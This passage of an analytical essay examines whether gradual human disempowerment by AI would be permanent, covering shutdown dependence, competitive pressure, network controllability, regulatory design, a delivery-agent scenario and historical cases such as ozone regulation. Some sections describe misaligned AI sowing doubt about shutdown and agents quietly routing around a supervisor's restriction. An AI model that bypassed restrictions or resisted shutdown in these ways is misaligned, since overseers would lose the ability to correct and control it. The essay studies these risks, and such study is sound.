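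If AI agents order most of a country's food, switching them all off could empty the shops within days. GideonF argues that society may come to depend on automated organisations so heavily that no principal would accept that kind of disruption. People who profit from the agents would lobby to make society more dependent on them. A minority of people or misaligned AI systems could also spread doubt about whether a shutdown would be safe, as tobacco companies once did about the harm of smoking.

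The loss would be permanent only if shutdown would always do more harm than any principal would accept, and no other way of regaining control did less harm. The second condition is doubtful if the systems remain obedient. Suppose agents place 90 per cent of food orders. The government could return two percentage points of the orders to people each month, finishing in 45 months, and have the agents train the new buyers in the meantime. It could also leave the agents running and change their instructions. So even if sudden shutdown were too harmful, people might still be able to steer the system or withdraw from it slowly.

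GideonF would reply that human back-ups may no longer be able to run such a complex economy. In that case, a slow withdrawal from AI would work only if people accepted a simpler, poorer economy. If the automated economy produced five times as much as people could manage without it, going back would cut total income by 80 per cent. People could survive on the remaining fifth if it matched what they live on today, but few electorates would vote for the cut, so the loss of influence would be practically irreversible. Regular exercises without AI, working back-ups and a limit on how much any essential service may delegate would make this less likely, provided people introduced them before the dependence grew.

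### When a veto loses to competitors

A company that overrules its AI may lose business to one that never does. In GideonF's account, the people an AI works for could respond by keeping a veto they never dare to use. If they did use it, fully automated rivals could drive them out of the market. Either way, people would keep at most formal authority.

Whether a gradual loss of human influence is permanent depends on whether human control has a one-off or a recurring cost. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and one keeps a working human veto. If the veto shrinks its business by 10 per cent once, and both firms then grow equally fast, its share of their combined business falls from 50 to 47 per cent and stays there. If the veto instead slows its annual growth to 20 per cent while the other firm grows at 22 per cent, its share falls to 30 per cent after 50 years and 16 per cent after 100,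 and keeps falling.

There are reasons to expect either pattern. If a firm's owners decide only how to spend the profits, an obedient AI could run the firm exactly as its rivals' AI systems run theirs, so the owners' control should put it at little disadvantage. But if people want to check individual decisions, they may take hours where a competitor takes seconds, and they would face that delay every day. Owners who want only the profits could therefore stay competitive more easily than a society that wants a say in how its economy works.

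The loss becomes permanent this way only if competition is also fierce and firms lack good substitutes for their AI systems. If a firm can switch off one AI system and start another within the hour, a veto disrupts its business very little. Customers may prefer firms with an accountable human manager, and a law could require every competitor to keep one. But such a law would have to cover foreign competitors too, or the country that passed it might lose business to countries that hadn't.

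### When nobody can agree

If everyone could switch off their AI systems together, nobody would fall behind the others by doing so. GideonF therefore holds that, however long automated organisations ran the world, human disempowerment would be permanent only if people never became good enough at coordinating to agree to stop.

GideonF compares the difficulty to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. Suppose two countries each get 3 points if both switch off their automated companies and 1 point if neither does. If only one country switches them off, it gets 0 points and the other gets 4. Each country gains a point by keeping its companies running, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 point instead of 3.

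That result holds if they play once. If they play every year, each can threaten to answer a breach by never cooperating again. With these payoffs, both then do better by keeping the agreement if they value next year's points at least a third as much as this year's. The argument for permanence therefore needs a reason why the game would be played only once, such as a cheat gaining a lead that nobody could close. The countries would also need to detect breaches and agree on how to divide the gains. AI negotiators might bargain according to preferences their developers set years earlier.

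A permanent loss also means that every future attempt to reverse it fails. If countries had a 2 per cent chance of reaching agreement each year, the chance that they would still have failed after a century would be 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent, and it would keep shrinking. But if the yearly chance began at 2 per cent and halved every ten years, the chance that they never agreed would be about 67 per cent. A low chance in any one year would therefore matter less than a chance that keeps falling. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect it to fall, since people would have less money, fewer useful allies in government and a less independent culture each decade. If people stopped that decline, even a small yearly chance of agreement would probably be enough in the long run.

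### Sahoo's reversibility threshold

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes a reversibility threshold, beyond which normal institutional processes can no longer rebuild people's capacity to govern. Institutions approach it as visible crises take money and staff away from long-term work, more work is delegated to AI, and experts leave. Past the threshold, the loss is irreversible in practice because rebuilding would cost so much more than using AI that no institution would choose it. The threshold moves with AI capability, so an institution could cross it without losing any capacity if AI improved enough.

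Sahoo does not estimate the threshold and leaves its value for major societal systems as a research question. The paper nevertheless gives the time until institutions reach it as 15 to 20 years in the baseline case and 8 to 50 years overall. These figures come from a simulation based on

C(t+1) = C(t) · (1 − δ·D(t) − α·u(t))

C is human capacity, D is the share of decisions delegated to AI, and u is 1 when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. The baseline sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09 a year. With full delegation from the start, capacity would fall by 17 per cent a year, leaving 6 per cent of the original level after 15 years and 2 per cent after 20. In the slowest scenario, capacity falls by 5 per cent a year and reaches the threshold after 40 to 50 years, when 13 to 8 per cent would remain. The published years therefore correspond to different levels of capacity, unless delegation proceeds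 differently in the two scenarios.

The equation also has no term for learning, so capacity can stay level or fall but never rise. Sahoo reports finding an irreversibility threshold for all the parameters tested, and that standard remedies only delay it. But changing the parameters cannot test whether people could recover, because the equation already rules out recovery.

The evidence behind the figures is weak too. The erosion rates come from studies of outsourcing, privatisation and forgetting. Sahoo attributes one of them to a 2021 study of organisational succession, but the work in the reference list is about superintelligence and corporate capitalism. A case study reports that US spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from about 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending. Since the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, the percentages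 must be shares of a much smaller total. The idea of a threshold is still useful for asking what recovery would require, but the dates are too poorly supported to rely on.

### Would AI advisers warn people in time?

People who can build AI that does what they want could ask it where their decisions were leading. A board considering a fully automated company could ask the AI whether shareholders would lose control, and the shareholders would have a selfish reason to listen. An AI adviser might also propose agreements that no human negotiator had thought of. On this view, gradual disempowerment requires either deceptive AI, which is a different problem, or powerful people who never ask AI where their decisions are leading.

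Some people would probably ask an AI for advice and then ignore it, as governments long ignored climate science. It also matters whom the AI serves. A ministry's AI might be completely honest and still help the ministry grow, because nobody had asked it to protect citizens from the ministry. And a leader told that automation will disempower people in a hundred years might still choose it for the benefits in the meantime.

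GideonF designed the eight routes so that they could occur even with superhuman advisers that do not scheme. Good advice would help most against routes that depend on a mistake, such as a board giving up its off-switch because it misjudges the consequences. It would help less where everyone understands the danger but anyone who acts alone loses out. Advisers could still help people design an agreement, so the objection makes permanence less likely, perhaps much less, but does not rule it out.

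### Could owners and voters reverse course?

AI systems may never own anything. If people hold all the shares in automated companies, they own the profits, can spend them as they like, and can replace the managers. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among cheap copies might push those wages down to what the systems cost to run, leaving them nothing to save. Voters could tax the companies, and politicians who let people go hungry while the economy boomed would have trouble winning elections. People seem unlikely to lose everything under these conditions unless somebody takes away their rights.

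Kulveit and colleagues would agree that the rights matter but doubt that they would remain secure. Someone who lives entirely on dividends depends on the state to enforce her claim to them, whereas a worker who loses her savings can earn more. They also cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite owning a great deal. The aristocrats might have kept more power if they had invested in factories early enough, as owners with good AI advisers presumably would.

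People can also keep formal rights after they lose effective control. The British tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king does not decide how to spend it. Critics of the comparison point out that English kings did not lose their power by quietly delegating it. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war, executed Charles I in 1649 and helped drive out James II in 1688. People with power often notice that they are losing it and fight back, though the kings lost.

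The objection succeeds if court rulings and election results still control the machines that enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues show why a government that no longer needed its citizens might want to ignore them, but not that it could do so if its automated police obeyed the law and a court could order them to stand down. If the police obeyed only the president, a vote would count for much less. Who can shut down the security forces may therefore matter more than who owns the companies.

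### Would some people still be in charge?

If AI systems do what their principals want, people still direct them. Many critics therefore expect power to concentrate in a few owners or officials, rather than humans losing it altogether. Humanity as a whole would keep its influence even though most people would lose theirs. This outcome fits the assumption of obedient AI better than a civilisation that nobody directs.

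GideonF's first route, dictatorship, doesn't clearly fit the post's own definition. A dictator is human, so a dictatorship leaves humanity without influence only if "humanity" means most people. GideonF responds partly by saying that concentrated power may be a stage on the way to AI control, because a small group could later hand control to AI for any of the reasons already given. Far fewer people would need to make that decision than in a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues add that competition constrains even those at the top. A chief executive who insists on human judgement may lose the job to one who doesn't.

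Concentrated human power might also be harder to undo than in the past. Dictators have depended on soldiers who could desert and workers who could strike, and they have eventually died. Automation would remove the first two limits, and an AI successor could continue a dictator's policies after death. Whether a person or a machine is in charge still matters a lot for recovery, though it may make little difference to someone with no vote or bargaining power. A human ruling group can split, change its mind or agree to share power, as Spain's parliament did in 1976.

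### Was there any control to lose?

David Manheim, commenting on GideonF's post, objects that "disempowerment" implies people currently have control to lose, when nobody has properly defined that control. If most citizens of a democracy wanted a particular company to turn off a data centre, they could not reliably force it to. Even a large majority could not force it quickly, because laws and procedures protect the company. Companies already ignore laws and a few people already hold much of the power, and Manheim thinks AI has had little to do with this so far.

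David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that this is wrong about the last couple of years. He says it is also wrong about the longer past if one counts other technologies that process information and model people in order to turn money into influence, such as algorithmic trading and marketing. He sees gradual disempowerment more as a continuation of such trends, whereas he says his co-author David Duvenaud would stress that things change once people become redundant. Manheim answers that the trend Krueger describes is at most a couple of decades old and holds only in narrow circumstances. Krueger roughly agrees, and calls the matter somewhat subjective and uncertain.

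Their exchange weakens the claim that AI has already taken much control away, but it bears less on whether such a loss would be permanent. A majority that cannot close a data centre this week may still be able to close it after two elections and a change in the law. That control is slow and unreliable, but the loss would become permanent only if it disappeared too. Duvenaud's version gives a clearer reason to expect that, because past concentrations of power still needed human workers and soldiers, and AI could remove that need.

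In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov asks which civilisation people need to control. Just as a country can govern itself without governing the world, people might keep a secure, well-resourced society of their own inside a larger civilisation that AI systems direct. Under GideonF's definition, this could count as permanent disempowerment, although many people might find it acceptable. This arrangement would last only if the AI systems outside continued to respect the border, and the people inside might be unable to make them do so.

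Manheim's point also exposes a gap in the argument's first premises. Much of what protected people was never control as Chin and colleagues define it, because nobody set a goal and steered towards it. Employers paid wages because they needed workers, and governments built schools partly because they needed educated taxpayers and soldiers. If AI removed those needs, restoring the old protection would mean making people necessary again, perhaps by forbidding machines to do useful work. Protecting people by steering would not require that, but they would have to set up controls where they had never needed any.

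## Can a complex adaptive system be steered without commanding every agent?

A regulator that wants to steer the purchasing market can't give orders to each of several thousand agents. It has to influence some of them and rely on the connections between agents to spread the effect. Network scientists have calculated the minimum number of agents it would need to influence in an idealised network. Their answer is precise, but it leaves out the agents' ability to adapt to the regulator, which economists and political scientists have studied for longer.

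### Counting the agents that need their own signal

The best-known calculation comes from *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), by Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási. Each node in the network has a state, such as the price an agent currently offers, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first influences the second. The states change according to

x'(t) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

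Here x lists the states, A gives the strengths of the arrows, u lists the signals from outside, and B specifies which nodes receive which signals. The network is controllable if some choice of signals can move it from any state to any other in finite time. Driver nodes are the nodes that need an independent signal.

Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, explain how to count them. A matching is a set of arrows in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. If M* is the largest matching in a network of N nodes, the number of driver nodes is

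N_D = max(N − |M*|, 1)

The driver nodes are those at which no arrow of the matching ends.

In a chain of four nodes, A → B → C → D, all three arrows can belong to the matching, so the network needs 4 − 3 = 1 driver node, which is A. A controller can set all four states by varying its signal to A in the right way over time, because the signal passes from A to B, then to C, then to D.

In a network where a hub has arrows to three leaves, a matching can contain only one arrow because all three start at the hub. The network therefore needs 4 − 1 = 3 driver nodes: the hub and two of the leaves. If the controller drives only the hub, the leaves move in fixed proportions, so a leaf that responds twice as strongly as another always moves twice as far, whatever the signal.

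The count holds for almost all arrow strengths, so we don't need to know them. It is also quick to compute, because a standard algorithm finds the largest matching almost at once. Testing every possible set of driver nodes instead would mean checking about 10^30 sets in a network of 100 nodes.

When Liu, Slotine and Barabási applied the method to real networks, they found that sparse and uneven ones were the hardest to control. According to MIT News, driver nodes make up around 80 per cent of sparse networks, such as gene regulatory networks, and closer to 10 per cent of dense ones, such as networks of neurons. Driver nodes tended not to be the best-connected nodes. This may be because a hub can match only one of its leaves, however many it has, as in the four-node example.

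Suppose one company supplies the software for 1,000 purchasing agents that don't influence one another. Full control takes 1,000 driver nodes, even though the company reaches every agent. If the agents negotiate with one another, the added links can greatly reduce that number. By this measure, the purchasing market became easier to control between January and December, which suggests that the measure is incomplete.

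### What the count leaves out

The 2011 calculation assumes that a node's state stays the same unless another node or an outside signal changes it. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues object in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (2011) that most real nodes don't behave like this. Proteins decay, and a neuron without input returns to its resting activity. Including this decay or return to rest in the model gives every node an arrow to itself. These arrows form a complete matching, so one signal is enough to control almost any network.

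Cowan and colleagues do not consider this a practical conclusion and use it to question the method. Liu and Barabási reply that the conclusion depends on every node returning to rest at a different rate. If all nodes return at the same rate, the number of driver nodes is the same as if they did not return to rest at all. The four-node hub needs three driver nodes if all three leaves have the same rate, two if only two leaves share a rate, and one if all three rates differ.

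*Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) also points out that a single signal may have to be connected to every node in the network, so one signal does not necessarily mean one agent. Cowan and colleagues show that a smaller set of nodes can be enough if arrows lead from it to all the others. A signal that reaches everyone at once is more like a published law than a command to one well-placed firm.

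Controllability also says nothing about effort. Suppose a supplier sends the same signal to two agents, whose responses fade at rates p and q. Moving them equally far in opposite directions takes more effort than moving them equally far in the same direction, by a factor of

((p + q)² + 4pq) / (p − q)²

if effort is the square of the signal added up over time and the supplier has as long as it likes. With rates of 10 and 20 per cent a month, the factor is 17. With rates of 10 and 11 per cent it is 881, so the signal has to be about 30 times as strong. Both pairs are controllable, but the second only on paper.

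According to Liu and Barabási, in large networks with a few very well-connected nodes, the effort needed for the hardest change grows roughly as e^(N/N_D), where N is the number of nodes and N_D is the number of driver nodes, the ones controlled directly. In a network of 1,000 nodes, using 200 driver nodes instead of 100 would cut that effort by a factor of about 150. Cowan and colleagues therefore consider it more important to ask whether a system is almost uncontrollable than whether it is controllable.

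Societies fit the theory badly in other ways too. The calculation needs an accurate map of who influences whom, which nobody has for a market. It also assumes that effects add up in proportion to their causes, so it can classify a system as uncontrollable even though people can control it. Liu and Barabási give the example of a stationary car, which a driver cannot move sideways in a linear approximation. Drivers do move cars sideways when they park, by combining steering with driving forwards and backwards.

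### Controlling less than everything

A regulator rarely needs to set every agent's state. *Target control of complex networks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2014) argues that full control of a large network is usually neither feasible nor necessary, and examines how many driver nodes are needed to control a chosen subset of nodes. In a network with no loops and only one path to each node, one driver node can control any set of targets that are all at different distances from it.

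For example, suppose a hub points to A and C, and A points to B. Full control takes two driver nodes. But a regulator that needs to control only B and C can do so through the hub alone, because B is two steps from the hub and C is one.

Agents that imitate their neighbours are even easier to lead. In pinning control, which Liu and Barabási also review, a controller holds a few nodes near a desired state, and the rest follow because each keeps moving towards the state of the nodes it is connected to. If the connections are strong enough, controlling one node can bring the whole network to that state. If purchasing agents copied contract terms from one another, the regulator might need to persuade only a few large firms to adopt a fair cancellation clause. This method works only when the goal is for all agents to do the same thing, and only while they benefit from imitating each other.

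It is also easier to bring a system to a state than to keep it there. Cowan and colleagues note that a controller needs at least as many independent signals as there are quantities to hold constant. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen argued similarly in 1952 that governments need at least as many policy instruments as targets. With a single fee on unread contracts, the regulator might hold the number of such contracts steady, but it would need a second instrument to protect the small suppliers' share of orders.

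### Agents that respond to the rule

In the equation for a network, the outside signal u changes the states but not A, the pattern of influence, whereas the agents in a complex adaptive system notice the signal and change A.

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities rely on it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." Suppose the purchasing regulator learns that attentive managers override about 2 per cent of their agents' orders, and requires every firm to reach that figure. A firm could meet the target by having its agent add two absurd orders to every hundred. The manager would reject those two and approve the rest unread.

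English ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood showed that some services recorded suspiciously many arrivals just under eight minutes and very few just over. But targets can also achieve part of their purpose. Carol Propper and colleagues compared English hospitals, which faced strict waiting-time targets, with Scottish hospitals, which did not, and found in 2008 that the targets had reduced long waits.

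The economist Robert Lucas made a related point about predictions in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). People base their decisions partly on the policy they expect, so a model fitted to their behaviour under one policy may fail under another. Suppose unemployment is normally 5 per cent and falls by half a point for every percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expect. If they expect 2 per cent inflation and the government produces 4, unemployment falls to 4 per cent. Once people expected 4 per cent inflation, unemployment would return to 5 per cent while inflation stayed at 4, so a government that had counted on a permanent reduction in unemployment would be wrong.

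Goodhart's law is about what a number means once people have a reason to influence it, while the Lucas critique is about whether past behaviour predicts the effect of a new rule. Both problems would affect a regulator that estimated A from last year's trades. Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and what they can do, since a new policy is less likely to change those. The purchasing regulator could also run copies of the agents under a draft rule and see what they do. That would show how today's agents respond, but not how firms would retrain them later.

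Neither argument implies that every rule fails. A rule weakens more when agents can easily satisfy its wording without serving its purpose.

### Caps and prices

Some policies steer a total and let the agents decide who contributes what. A regulator can cap the total by issuing a fixed number of permits that firms can trade, or it can charge a price for each unit and let the total adjust. If the purchasing regulator issued permits for 1,000 unread contracts a day, firms whose managers could easily read more contracts would sell their permits to firms whose managers could not, and the regulator would not have to know which firms were which.

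Martin Weitzman compared the two methods in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Suppose the regulator is unsure what compliance will cost. The expected advantage of a price over a cap is then

Δ = σ²·(c − b) / (2c²)

where σ² measures the uncertainty about the cost of the next unit of reduction, c is how steeply that cost rises as firms reduce more, and b is how steeply the harm from one more unit rises with the total. If b is larger than c, a cap is better. A market that might pass a point of no return at 2,000 unread contracts a day therefore calls for a cap, while one in which each extra contract does about the same small harm calls for a fee.

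There is good evidence that both can work. In January 2006, Stockholm began to charge drivers for crossing a ring around the inner city. Traffic across the ring fell by about a fifth, largely recovered after the trial ended in July, and fell again when the charge became permanent in 2007. Because traffic changed each time the charge started or stopped, other explanations are unlikely. Drivers did adapt, for instance by buying alternative-fuel cars, which were exempt until the government phased the exemption out. But most of the reduction lasted, perhaps because the charge is hard to avoid except by not crossing the ring.

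The main evidence for national caps comes from the United States, which capped sulphur dioxide from power plants in 1995. Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins reported in 2013 that these emissions fell by 36 per cent between 1990 and 2004, although the plants generated 25 per cent more electricity from coal. Cheaper rail transport of low-sulphur coal explains part of the fall.

The law required power plants to have instruments that measured what came out of their chimneys. An unread contract is harder to define than those emissions. If the regulator capped the number of unread contracts, agents could write fewer and larger ones. If it capped their value, a manager could scroll through a contract and declare it read. A cap also doesn't control who holds the permits, so one firm might buy most of them.

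### Rules made by the people who live under them

A group that shares a resource can also write and enforce its own rules. Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist, studied communities that had managed pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations, along with others that had failed. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight design principles that the lasting arrangements had in common:

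1. Clear boundaries define the resource and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people may take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
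7. Governments respect the group's right to organise itself.
8. In larger systems, groups are nested inside bigger ones, each with its own tasks.

One of her cases is the Swiss village of Törbel, which in 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The rule needs no forecast and is hard to cheat, because a villager claiming more cows would have to grow the hay for them.

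Ostrom also distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules settle daily matters such as how many cows may graze. Collective-choice rules settle who may change the operational rules, and constitutional rules settle who may change the collective-choice rules. If the collective-choice rules let villagers change a bad grazing limit, they can do so at their next meeting without asking a parliament, which shortens the delay in the control loop. Many local groups can also try many more responses than one central regulator, which helps provide the variety that Ashby's law requires.

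Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found the principles well supported overall, though they recommended splitting some of them up. Most of this evidence is observational, so communities that already got on well may have found it easier both to adopt the principles and to preserve their pastures.

The evidence is also mostly local. The groups in Ostrom's own cases ranged from about 50 to 15,000 people, who depended heavily on the resource and usually expected to stay. In 1999, Ostrom and four co-authors listed reasons why the lessons might not carry over to global problems. One was that faster change makes it harder to learn from experience, which is also the difficulty with governance lag.

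Villagers who overgraze a pasture harm themselves and their neighbours, so the people who write the rules also suffer if the rules are bad. If purchasing firms wrote their own rules, however, much of the harm from bad rules would fall on small suppliers and consumers, and the firms might use their meetings to agree on prices. The third principle would require giving suppliers a vote, and somebody other than the firms would have to insist on it.

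### Keeping at least one restriction that works

A rule can also fail when nobody is trying to get around it. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) describes a delivery system made up of AI agents. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles, and repair agents keep communications working. At first, every delivery needs a new route, so a human supervisor can close a region by withholding routes to it.

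The agents then improve as checkers keep verified routes for later use and repair agents learn to restore broken relays. Deliveries speed up, and routine compliance checks find nothing wrong. But the next time the supervisor withholds routes to a region, a checker passes an old route through a repaired relay to a dispatcher, and vehicles keep arriving there. Every agent has acted within its role. Han and Boyle call such a restriction "operable but ineffective". The approval rule in the purchasing market is another example, because the named employee now signs without reading.

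They propose judging a system by whether any restriction still works. For a system with history h, the set of usable interventions is

F(h) = {J : Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u}

J is an intervention that the supervisor has the authority and resources to carry out. Risk is the worst-case probability that the prohibited effect still occurs within a set period, given a declared range of ways the agents might adapt. Service is how much useful work continues. A system remains reversible as long as F(h) contains at least one intervention at every step of its growth.

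Suppose the risk ceiling ε is 1 per cent and the service floor u is 80 per cent of normal deliveries. With invented figures, the delivery system might look like this:

| Intervention | Risk before agents learn | Risk after | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold routes | 0.5% | 60% | 90% |
| Require a current permit for every dispatch | 0.5% | 0.5% | 85% |
| Shut everything down | 0% | 0% | 0% |

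Shutting the system down satisfies any risk ceiling but fails any service floor above zero. After the agents have learned, only the permit system meets both requirements. If nobody has built one, no option meets both, even though the supervisor can still withhold routes as easily as before.

Han and Boyle therefore recommend a control handoff: putting a new, tested means of intervention in place before an old one loses its effect. The supervisor first tests whether the new mechanism blocks the prohibited effect and preserves enough service. It then takes over the right to use the mechanism, carries over any restrictions already in force, and retires the old mechanism only once the switch leaves no gap. The permit is a good replacement because it controls whether a dispatch can happen. Control over fresh routes lost its effect as the agents learned, because they needed those routes to gain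 the ability to deliver but not to keep it.

An intervention may also work without anyone being able to show that it does. If no one records an agent's handover of dispatch authority, the supervisor cannot rule out that somebody is bypassing the permit. Han and Boyle suggest recording what each restriction assumes and which events, such as any new relay, should trigger a new test. They would also let a supervisor impose limited restrictions immediately but require new evidence and independent approval to lift them, since it takes less evidence to justify stopping than restarting.

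Han and Boyle propose a research agenda and report no experiments, so they do not show that handoffs work. Their proposed studies would compare handoffs with fixed gates and periodic reviews. They acknowledge that the permit is easy to add once the bypass is known, and that the hard part is knowing about the bypass in advance. The worst case covers only the adaptations that somebody thought to declare, while Goodhart's law is largely about unexpected ones. The framework also needs a supervisor with authority over the whole system. Where agents belong to many organisations, as in the purchasing market, Han and Boyle leave open which partial restrictions would together be enough for control.

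Even so, the framework is more useful than asking whether a regulator still has its powers. The purchasing regulator could have tested its approval rule in April by slipping a few bad orders into the queue and counting how many the managers caught.

### Seven ways to organise AI agents

How a group is organised can change what it achieves, even if its members stay the same. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) tested this with groups of AI agents modelled on seven historical governments. Three were chains in which each agent passed its work to the next. Two others added reviewers who could reject the work. The group modelled on Edo Japan split the work among agents working in parallel, and the one modelled on Athens had seven agents vote on a proposal.

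Each structure, and a single agent for comparison, was tested with three language models on two sets of tasks. PinchBench has 23 fairly short office tasks, such as drafting emails, and ClaweBench has 104 longer ones. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Structure | PinchBench: MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | ClaweBench: MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
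| Single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 | 45.0 | 47.3 | 20.0 |
| Qin-Han China (chain) | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 | 49.8 | 55.0 | 25.4 |
| Soviet Union (chain) | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 | 47.1 | 55.5 | 23.6 |
| Mongol Empire (chain) | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 51.4 | 23.6 |
| Tang China (one review) | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 | 44.9 | 49.5 | 21.9 |
| United States (five reviews) | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 | 37.9 | 51.5 | 15.7 |
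| Edo Japan (parallel) | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 | 42.6 | 47.8 | 16.7 |
| Athens (vote) | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 | 42.5 | 49.8 | 15.9 |

On PinchBench, the best of the seven structures scored 45 to 61 points higher than the worst, depending on the model, and each model did best with a different structure. On ClaweBench, the gap was 8 to 12 points.

The Tang structure shows how a rule can suit one kind of agent and not another. Its reviewer sends unsatisfactory plans back for revision. MiniMax got its best PinchBench score under this structure. With Kimi, the reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the 32-step limit without approval. An organisation that switched from MiniMax to Kimi and kept the same review procedure could go from good results to having most of its tasks stall.

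These figures are uncertain because Fei and colleagues ran each combination only once, so they can't tell how much the scores would vary between runs. If scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 40 points, an average over 23 tasks has a standard error of about 8. The governance structures also differed in the number of agents and in the instructions each agent received, so prompt wording may explain some of the differences in scores, although Fei and colleagues describe the structure as the only thing that varied.

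The experiment provides very little evidence about societies. A structure with five reviewers is a poor model of the United States, and people don't mainly want a government to finish office tasks. The agents had no interests of their own, could not leave or rebel, and worked under fixed rules. Above all, the scores measure how well a group completes its tasks, not whether anyone outside could redirect it. To test that, an experimenter would have to change the group's goal halfway through, let the agents learn what the reviewers reject, and see whether the reviewers could still stop them.

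## Which systems that outran their rules were brought back?

Evidence on regaining control of real systems has to come from history, because no experimenter can change a whole society's goals halfway through and watch the result. Five cases have good records: ozone-depleting chemicals, cod fishing off Newfoundland, privately traded derivatives, automated share trading and antibiotic resistance. All five systems grew in small steps until the rules no longer fitted, or grew with hardly any rules.

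### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came onto the market around 1930 as coolants for refrigerators. They aren't flammable or poisonous, so over the next four decades manufacturers also used them in spray cans, foams and air conditioners, and no new use looked dangerous. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* that CFCs were dangerous because they are so stable. The gases last 40 to 150 years, long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine that destroys ozone.

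The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, which no model had predicted. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, 13 years after the warning about CFCs, and it took effect in January 1989.

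The original Montreal Protocol came very late, and it was too weak because it only required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. But it also let a large majority of members tighten the timetable for any chemical already on the list, and such a change binds every member without a new round of ratification. Governments first used this power in 1990, about 18 months after the treaty took effect. They used it again in 1992 to bring the end of CFC production in industrial countries forward to 1996.

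It also helped that a few chemical companies made most of the CFCs. The largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply and could expect to sell the substitutes. The treaty also changed the incentives that make such agreements collapse. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so a country gained little by refusing to join, and a fund paid poorer members' costs.

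The drift has stopped, but restoring the ozone layer will take most of this century. Levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to their level before the ozone hole, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trept*, an update from the UN's World Meteorological Organization. It repeats the 2022 scientific assessment's projection that ozone will return to 1980 values by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Recovery is slow because nobody can remove the gases from the atmosphere. CFC-12, one of the most common, has a lifetime of about 100 years, so even with no new emissions its concentration takes about 70 years to halve.

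These dates may slip. Researchers expect the ozone hole to recover by the 2070s, according to the news report *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, 2026). The full version of the next official assessment is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

The size of the ozone hole is a poor guide to progress from one year to the next. WMO (2026) reports that the peak ozone shortfall in 2025 was 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. A year later, the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributes this to unusually strong winds around Antarctica. In the same announcement, Paul Newman, a University of Maryland scientist who has long led NASA's ozone research team, estimates that the hole could have been about 3.5 million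 square kilometres larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been the same as in 2000. A regulator who looked only at the hole would have seen strong progress in 2025 and a serious setback in 2026, whereas concentrations of these chemicals change much more steadily.

Measuring concentrations also exposed cheating. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in 2018 that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 25 per cent since 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions had fallen back by 2019, so monitoring and response worked, but took about seven years.

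A legal exemption may do more lasting damage. The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that companies use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak and that this use would decline. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that 3.6 per cent typically leaks and find that use has grown. If these emissions continue, they could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. So even the most successful of the five responses now has a governance lag.

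### Northern cod

European boats had fished for cod off Newfoundland for more than four centuries before factory trawlers, which freeze their catch at sea, arrived in the 1950s. The catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968. In 1977, Canada extended its fishing waters to 200 nautical miles, which gave it authority over most of the stock. From then on, the fishery had one main regulator, annual quotas and a scientific service to advise on them.

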